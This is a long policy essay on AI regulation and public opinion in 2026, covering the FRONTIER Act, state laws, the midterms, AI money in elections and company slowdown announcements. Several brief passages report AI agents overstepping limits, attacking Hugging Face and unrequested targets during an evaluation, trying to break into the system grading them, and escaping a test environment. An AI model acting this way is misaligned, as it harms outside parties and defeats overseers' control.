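The delays concern another part of the act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for many uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Large European companies had asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Commission proposed the postponement even though Europeans are more nervous about AI than people in most other regions.

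### The main bill before Congress

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

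The duties grow with the developer's size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety plan and pass an independent audit every year |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also give a licensed outside evaluator continuous access to assess the company's safeguards |

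The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either.

The evaluators would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An absolute opponent of frontier AI would reject that test because they believe no benefit could justify the model. The bill is much closer to what Ruth would want.

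Its sponsors also argue from consequences. Obernolte says it will protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to his office. Another sponsor, Representative Scott Peters, credits "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving an earlier draft, in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

The timing also suggests that events and experts mattered more than voters. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in federal policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House had spent months dismissing such dangers. Public concern in Pew's surveys was no higher in June 2026 than in 2023, so it can't easily explain the sudden change in policy.

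### Rival drafts and private talks

In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The government would have to prove this in court, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue an order first.

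The public had no part in drafting Anthropic's bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that policymakers had wanted to see its ideas as a bill and that it had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

Critics had an effect once the bill's text was public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic then promised to rewrite part of the bill. But this pressure came from safety advocates, who follow such bills closely, and not from voters at large.

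The Senate was also negotiating privately. LaCasse reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began work on a bipartisan bill largely because Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. The senators came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

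Senator Bernie Sanders planned a more drastic bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. A ban on superintelligence comes closer than any other federal proposal to what absolute opponents of frontier AI would want. But Sanders spoke of AI's "extraordinary dangers", and someone who fears those dangers could support the bill without thinking that safe superintelligence would be wrong.

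### Overriding state laws

AI companies have long asked for a single set of national rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* attributes the removal to the arguments of worker and consumer advocates, who said the provision would take away tools states were already using. Governors, attorneys general and children's groups also opposed it.

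The defeat of the ten-year ban may be the most important thing that public pressure has done for safety rules. The ban would probably have blocked SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the Senate vote. But the people who defeated the ban were mostly defending laws on other subjects, such as children, jobs and fraud.

In December 2025, President Trump tried again to block state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The draft was supposed to spare state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centers, two subjects the public felt strongly about, but not safety rules for frontier AI.

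The FRONTIER Act has a narrower override. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the official summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. It would leave in place state laws that protect minors and rules on how people and businesses use AI. If a future administration enforced the Act's federal duties, they could replace much of what the state safety laws require.

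### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | What set it off | Sponsors' main arguments | Risk addressed | Possible effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data-center votes | 40 of 41 went against data centers | Residents' opposition | Practical, with some appeals to fairness | Bills, land, water, noise | Indirect, through computing power |
| New York data-center pause | Ordered in July 2026 for up to a year | Public opposition and a bill in the legislature | Practical | Environment and power grid | Indirect, through computing power |
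| Illinois AI therapy ban | In force since August 2025 | Reports of chatbots posing as therapists | Patient safety and licensing | Bad care | Almost none |
| California SB 243 (companions) | In force since January 2026 | Deaths of teenagers | Strongly moral | Harm to children | Almost none |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Veto of SB 1047 and an expert report | Practical | Catastrophe | Direct |
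| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Legislators and safety advocates | Practical | Catastrophe | Direct |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Earlier state laws and safety advocates | Mostly practical | Catastrophe | Direct |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; Commission proposed delaying high-risk rules | Commission plan of 2021, then ChatGPT | Moral for bans, practical for models | Many, including catastrophe | Direct, through the rules on models |
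| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Expert drafting and new model abilities | Practical | Catastrophe | Direct, but would override state safety laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Company promised revisions | Requests from policymakers, according to Anthropic | Practical | Catastrophe | Direct, but disputed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it in July 2025 | Companies' wish for a single rulebook | Practical | Cost of differing state laws | Would probably have blocked state safety laws |

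Public pressure is easiest to trace in the first two rows of the table, but neither measure requires anyone to test or secure a model. Public feeling also contributed much to the companion law, whose supporters argued in moral terms more openly than those of any other American law in the table. The laws aimed directly at catastrophe have the weakest link to public pressure.

Public opinion may still help a safety bill pass without having inspired it. A legislator who privately doubts the bill may vote for it because opposing it would look bad, and a governor may sign it for the same reason. This is hard to test because companies' support and a bill's modest demands could produce the same votes. New York is a partial test, since Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before signing it and faced no obvious political consequences.

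The public's role may also have grown during 2026, and voters may influence later bills more than they influenced the laws in the table. Representative Bill Foster told Politico that AI is consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, when he talks to voters at home. He was arguing for a new committee on AI, so he had reason to stress this, and few voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI so high. But that poll came before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and before Coxon's warning in September.

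### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says anger over data centers helped them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his successful Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a temporary halt to building them.

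AI was rarely the main campaign issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Democrats did well across the country, and candidates who attacked data centers also talked about many other issues. Those attacks didn't prevent candidates from winning in Ohio or Texas, but the results don't show how many votes they changed. The results also provide little evidence about support for safety rules.

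AI money came from two main networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among its largest donors. Public First favors stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

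AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger total because it includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than twice as much as AI groups did. The table shows some of the main races.

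| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, according to Stan, or $4.1 million in AI money according to White | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
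| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
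| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

The two networks spent about $23 million on the New York primary alone, nearly 30% of all the AI money. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, but it did not get an opponent of regulation in his place, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore not clear evidence that voters rejected safety rules.

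Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Republicans did badly in general, so the money may have made little difference either way. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, and a group can claim a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency groups using this strategy to appear more powerful than they are.

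The election may have weakened the industry more by showing candidates that its support can be a liability. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups were already changing tactics before the vote in response to a bipartisan backlash. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A legislator who no longer fears that money can support a strict safety bill at less political risk, but she can also satisfy angry voters by opposing a data center.

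### Lawsuits by the states

State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, can also act on public opposition by suing under existing consumer-protection law, without waiting for new legislation. Florida and eight other states have brought suits against OpenAI. Like SB 243, these suits concern identifiable victims and barely address catastrophic risk.

California's suit of November 2026, by contrast, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If California wins, developers would have a strong financial reason to keep their models under control during testing, which is also one of the aims of safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply to all businesses, so states could probably keep bringing such suits even if Congress overrode SB 53.

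## Would moral opposition slow the development of dangerous AI?

People who condemn AI can affect its development without a new law by refusing to work for AI companies, invest in them, supply them or buy from them. By December 2026, opponents had delayed some data centers, but the leading developers still had plenty of money and were gaining customers. Moral pressure may have made it easier for employees to speak up, though events inside the companies explain most of what they said.

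### Miller's argument

In 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash could do more than regulation to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expected ordinary AI to put some people out of work, disgust others with sexual chatbots and fake pornography, and help criminals hurt people. The public has learned to fear artificial minds from films and novels since *Frankenstein*, so a scandal would only have to connect that fear to a real product.

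Miller expected anger at AI products to then become a stigma on the people who make them. The public would see AI research as evil, parents would disown children who did it, and landlords would refuse to rent to researchers. He expected most researchers to leave the field, because they are used to admiration and could earn good salaries in other kinds of software.

The stigma would also spread to anyone who did business with AI companies. Investors who avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling would avoid AI too, and a large corporation might have to sell or close its AI division to save its share price. Chip makers, banks and law firms would turn AI companies away to protect their reputations.

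Finally, stigma would make formal rules easier to pass and enforce. Miller cites chemical weapons and human cloning, which governments restricted after the public came to abhor them. People who thought AGI research was evil would report it to the authorities, as they would report human trafficking.

The argument doesn't require the public to understand catastrophic risk. An illustrator who hates image generators and a father who hates sexual chatbots would both help make AI research disreputable, and fewer people would then work on frontier AI.

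But each step could fail. Moral campaigns also targeted the internet and video games over sex and violence, and both industries kept growing. People often condemn particular uses of a technology without condemning the technology itself, and few Americans absolutely oppose every use of AI. Miller himself was unsure whether people could organize a global stigma.

### Permission, concessions and friction

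Some people who work on AI safety make a more modest argument that doesn't depend on anyone becoming an outcast. They think public dislike slows risky development in three ways.

One way moral opposition could slow the development of dangerous AI is by making people more willing to speak out. In the early twentieth century, American journalists exposed the abuses of large corporate trusts because they knew that readers already resented the trusts, and their articles made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to break them up. An AI researcher who knows of a dangerous secret may likewise be more willing to reveal it if she expects the public to thank her.

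Public dislike also leads companies to make concessions. Oil companies spent heavily on looking environmentally friendly. Much of this was just publicity, but a public promise gives activists, investors and regulators something to hold a company to. In 2018, after years of pressure from investors, ExxonMobil published a report on its climate risks.

Third, a hostile public creates legal obstacles by encouraging city councils to refuse permits and attorneys general to sue. Even when these efforts fail, they may make a company more careful, because it can't predict which ambitious politician will try next.

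Another part of this argument is that public opinion stops things more easily than it starts them. Public opposition helped defeat the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act and the Keystone XL oil pipeline, but it did not produce a new health system or energy policy. If the argument is right, public opinion should help those who want to slow AI down more than those who want to speed it up.

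The record on AI partly supports the idea that moral opposition would slow dangerous development. Voters blocked data centers, and public pressure helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. But opponents can most easily stop projects that need approval. A data center needs permits from a town, whereas American companies can start training a new model without asking anyone. A licensing law would give the public a decision to influence, but someone would first have to get it passed.

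### Who would leave?

Stigma's effect on recruitment is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who never apply. The best evidence on why people choose one AI company over another comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who has a stake in the answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

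If he is right, moral concern affects which AI company people join more than whether they join one. That could raise safety standards without slowing any company down. The effect may also be smaller than he thinks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which may give other companies a false impression of what recruits care about.

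Stigma could even make AI more dangerous if the most scrupulous people left first. Miller himself wrote that researchers who stay in stigmatized fields such as behavior genetics tend to be disagreeable and thick-skinned, because the others have left. In an AI company, the people most troubled by public condemnation may include many of its safety researchers.

Suppose a company has 900 people making its models more capable and 100 making them safe. If stigma drove out 10% of the capabilities staff and 30% of the safety staff, 810 and 70 would remain. The company would then have nearly twelve capabilities staff for every safety researcher, up from nine. It might build its next model slightly later and understand it less well.

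Whether moral opposition slows the development of dangerous AI depends on what people condemn. If they object to making models more powerful but respect the work of making them safe, researchers can switch from one to the other without resigning. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects on alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and related work. But if the public condemns everyone who works for an AI company, switching to safety work won't spare researchers that condemnation.

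People who leave AI companies can also do some good from outside. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted three senators to begin work on a bill, and he may have affected policy more by leaving than he could have by staying.

Companies may soon depend less on human researchers anyway. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes the acceleration of AI since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. Miller expected a backlash to take up to twenty years to develop. Companies might not need most of their researchers by the time a stigma was strong enough to drive them away, although each researcher who remained would be harder to replace.

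### Speaking up

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. They argued that automated research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

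The security incident at OpenAI is a more direct explanation for the letter than public hostility, though hostility could have made signing easier. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter followed the incident. Overall public concern was no higher that summer than in 2023.

Signing the letter also wasn't clearly an act of defiance. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. A junior researcher takes little risk by signing the same letter as her chief scientist, and signing doesn't commit her to quit or refuse any work.

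Objecting alone seems harder. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of harming their reputations. In a meeting, a worker may care more about her reputation with colleagues than about the approval of strangers who dislike AI. Public opinion could still help her if she later went to a journalist, since she would have a sympathetic audience and perhaps another job to go to.

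### Money

Investors have not shunned AI companies. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that it raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week, and by December 4 were about 45% above it.

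Some pension funds or wealthy families may have declined to invest on moral grounds, but others bought the shares instead. Boycotts of profitable companies generally have this weakness, because any fall in the share price makes the company a better bargain for investors who don't object. To deprive a company of capital, moral objectors would have to control so much of the world's investment money that the remaining investors couldn't replace them.

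The largest technology companies can also pay for AI out of their other businesses. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of this is for AI, but a planned increase of up to 80% in one year is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capital.

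Critics of Miller's argument object that AI offers far greater rewards than the fields that stigma has held back. Human cloning promised uncertain gains to a few people, whereas a company that makes AI slightly better at office work can sell the improvement to almost every business. Developers therefore have more reason to put up with condemnation, and more money to pay employees who are willing to put up with it too.

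Miller replied that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that other stigmatized fields had also promised to transform society. He added that once the public thinks a technology is evil, it stops believing that the technology will do much good. The survey by Eriksson and colleagues gives this some support, since opponents and supporters of a use of AI barely agreed about its benefits.

His reply is more convincing about voters, who can dismiss a promised cure for cancer, than about investors, who can read the company's accounts. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters before it went public. If investors do abandon AI, disappointing profits are a more likely cause than shame. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in, so a fall in their investors' confidence could slow construction quickly. Moral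 opposition might contribute to that fall if it kept customers away.

### Data centers and computing power

Local opposition to data centers has had the clearest physical effect on the industry. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion in American projects that opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. That figure overstates the loss of computing power, because a project's value covers many years of construction and a delayed project may still open.

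The rapid growth in spending also limits what such delays can achieve. If opponents had permanently prevented a tenth of the four companies' planned spending for 2026, the companies would still have spent about $666 billion, 62% more than in 2025. If spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would make up the missing tenth in about nine weeks. To hold computing power steady, opponents would have to stop nearly all growth everywhere the companies could build.

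Local opposition to data centers might slow the growth of ordinary AI services more than the development of frontier models, because developers can choose how to use the computers they have. A company short of computing power could raise prices or limit free use of its chatbot, and keep its best chips for training its next model. Opposition could slow frontier development more if training needs one very large site and opponents happen to block it, but most local campaigns have targeted whatever a company proposed nearby, whether or not it was meant for training.

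### Customers and hidden models

Consumers have shown little sign of boycotting AI. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion in total. People with moral objections seem to use AI less, as in the grading task described earlier, but new users have far outnumbered any who quit.

Even a successful boycott might miss the models that matter most for safety. The public gets angry about things it can see, such as fake videos, companion chatbots and AI-written homework, but a model that a company is still testing is out of view. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei describes them attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to break into the system that graded them. His other main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves. A company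 could allow this without releasing anything.

Public anger could even widen the gap between what companies build and what they sell. If customers complained about a new model, a company might hold it back from the public but still use it for research. Safeguards on the released product would improve, but the company would keep using the more capable model to build its successor.

Products do pay for research, so defenders of Miller's argument can answer that a boycott would eventually affect the hidden models too, but the link is loose. A company may earn most of its money from businesses that use AI for coding or customer service, and managers at those businesses are less likely than a parent or an artist to give it up on principle. Investors may also fund the research for years in the hope of later profits.

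### The announcements of November 30

Both leading American developers called for a slower or more limited advance on November 30, 2026. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

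Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He said no incident had prompted it. In his September essay, he had given AI's accelerating role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face as his two reasons for slowing down in general.

Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They made the case for human control in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also argued shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI said it had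 paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. The proposal did not set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

These reasons concern danger, not public disapproval. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and OpenAI said that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But an executive can want the public to deliberate without having changed his plans in response to public anger.

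Executives may have had reasons they did not state. Lotz notes that Amodei's essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, while calls for restrictions were growing in Washington and power there was about to change hands. In September, Karpf had already questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Such a company might want to reassure voters, influence a coming law or protect its lead, and still be sincere about the danger. The timing fits all of these motives, so it is not enough to establish that public opinion was one of them.

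Some readers doubted that the delay was real. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on an online forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have been doing other work anyway. Another answered that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee might expose it. Public hostility is supposed to make employees feel permitted to speak out in this way.

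Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, writes that AI executives think cheerful publicity can end people's hatred of AI. His article is openly hostile to them, but if he is right, public anger would lead to more advertising before it led to a pause in development.

The delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI, whatever its cause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely slowing the industry as a whole.

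The companies' approach also differs from stigma in its timing. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. A company can end a pause when its safeguards are ready, but nobody can time a stigma for the years when delay is most useful or lift it once models pass safety tests. This lack of control would be a problem for people who want frontier AI built carefully, though not for those who think building it is wrong in itself.

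### Rivals and armies

A backlash in one country could let developers elsewhere catch up. This is one reason Amodei rejects a complete halt, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If stigma slowed American companies by two years and didn't slow Chinese ones, it would delay the most capable AI in the world by a year at most, and Chinese companies would build it instead of American ones.

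Miller argued in 2023 that the United States was the only significant developer of AGI, so American companies were driving any arms race and had the duty to stop. That argument is weaker now that the American lead is a year or less. It also depends on people in several countries moralizing AI at about the same time, but surveys have found Asians much more excited about AI than Americans are.

A shorter slowdown avoids much of the problem. American companies could slow down by a few months and still be ahead, especially if the government restricted exports of advanced chips, as Amodei recommends. Agreements between governments could allow a longer slowdown. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although a hotline would not itself slow development.

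AI development could also move into the same country's military. Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, and a government that agreed would probably keep them even if the public found chatbots repugnant. In the nine-country survey on military AI, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses. A defense ministry doesn't need private investors or customers, and it can forbid its researchers to talk about their work. If stigma pushed frontier AI from companies into secret programs, fewer people would be building it, but outsiders would be much less likely to learn that something had gone wrong.

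## Would moral opposition lead to better or worse safety laws?

Even if moral opposition barely slows AI companies, it could change the laws they must obey. Campaigners and policy writers disagree about whether it would improve those laws. Most argue about whether to build a popular movement for AI safety, not about moral conviction itself. But the two are hard to separate, because people with strong convictions do much of a movement's unpaid work and are less willing than others to compromise.

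### Getting Congress to act

Alex McCoy, then an organizer at the campaign group Humans First, argued in spring 2026 that Congress will pass AI laws and that the organized groups that take part will shape them. He said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that safety advocates can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. He expected the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, because talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people into the street. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

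Safety advocates had mostly relied on experts who worked inside governments and companies, and some of the results did not last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included transparency rules that these experts wanted, but President Trump rescinded it, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts. Cancelling an order that few voters have heard of does a president almost no political harm.

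In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht warned that a movement would squander support that safety advocates already had from the public and that politicians believed was genuine. A senator who gets 5,000 calls about AI treats them as a sign of how many other voters feel the same way. If she learns that a wealthy foundation organized the calls, she can infer much less from them about other voters, and she may start to doubt the calls that nobody organized. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was real.

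The other asset was experts' credibility. Few politicians know the field well, so they may judge all of it by its most visible protesters. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, parted ways with its public engagement director, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language.

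Humans First soon became a test of Leicht's warning. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The group launched in March 2026 with a left wing under McCoy and a right wing under Amy Kremer, a conservative activist who had helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. In April it became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair, and McCoy later left.

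Opponents attacked the group's origins much as Leicht had predicted. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the group to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety work. The article quoted a conservative organization's claim that effective altruists hire Republicans to make a Democratic agenda look bipartisan. On the left, Spitfire News questioned the group's praise for a Republican senator.

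It is less clear whether these attacks did any damage. Transformer found them mostly on social media and in private conversations in Washington, though Transformer's main funder has also given money to the Center for AI Safety. At a protest that Humans First co-hosted in Kenilworth, New Jersey, the people Transformer interviewed knew little about the group beyond its name. They had come to stop a local data center, and their anger was genuine regardless of who paid for the national campaign.

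Leicht and McCoy differ less than they seem to. Both want organized groups to pressure Congress, but Leicht prefers separate groups for young people, workers or artists, each with its own cause. His model is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned against AI-generated sexual images of children. He objects to recruiting such groups into a single movement under the name of AI safety.

An experiment on legislative staff could help decide between McCoy's and Leicht's views. Researchers could send all the staff the same expert briefing on a safety bill and, at random, tell some about a large volunteer campaign for it, some about a foundation-funded campaign, and the rest about no campaign. McCoy would expect staff who heard about the volunteers to take more interest in the bill than those who heard of no campaign. If Leicht is right, staff who heard about the foundation-funded campaign should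 trust even the briefing less.

### Would other causes help safety or crowd it out?

Sherman, who fears extinction most, thinks campaigners must take "side roads" by appealing to worries people already have. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, so a campaign on it alone would start with few supporters. McCoy says that job losses, surveillance and catastrophic risk all stem from billionaires who answer to nobody. If so, a parent angry about chatbots might come to support tests for dangerous models.

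Leicht expects the parent's cause to win instead. Labor and environmental groups have far more members and lobbyists than safety groups do. When a coalition has to choose between protecting truck drivers and securing model weights, it will probably put the truck drivers first.

Safety rules are also hard for a movement to campaign on, because experts keep revising them. Leicht notes that a movement built around limiting models to 10²⁵ computing operations would now have an unworkable demand. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher. Experts can change such a number quickly, but members who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal.

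Members also cannot easily tell whether their campaign is making people safer. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and use the counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. But if a testing law halved the risk of an AI catastrophe, daily life would look the same.

The first big bill from this coalition gives Leicht some support. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building data centers. It would last until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising utility bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill did not define "safe" or "effective". Sanders talked at length about existential risk when he announced it, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

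But the bill still addressed safety, and it also restricted exports so that AI development wouldn't move abroad. Transformer calls safety advocates a very junior partner in the coalition, but concludes that joining it may be the only way to get catastrophic risk considered at all.

Some evidence suggests that concern about one danger doesn't displace concern about another. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who encountered warnings about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate harms held steady or grew while people debated extinction.

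Both works tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Leicht fears the opposite, that present harms will distract from catastrophe, which the experiment didn't test. People can also worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills in the same week.

The legislatures of California, Illinois and New York have so far each passed both an AI safety law and a measure on chatbots or data centers. This suggests that popular causes don't always crowd out safety rules, though these states may simply be more willing to regulate than most. Congress passes far fewer laws, so a child-safety bill there is more likely to take up the time an AI safety bill needs.

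Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that broad coalitions are good at blocking laws and bad at writing them, which fits this record fairly well. Nashville musicians and people who fear extinction could both oppose the ten-year ban on state laws without agreeing on anything else, but to write a law they would have to agree on what to put in it.

He would therefore keep rules that need precision out of the public eye for now, and let experts, companies and legislators negotiate them. He admits that postponing the public's say on democratic questions troubles him, but argues that elected officials may try to find a solution first and let voters judge it. The plan also depends on companies being willing to compromise. He concedes that if they fight every rule, advocates have good reason to stir up the public.

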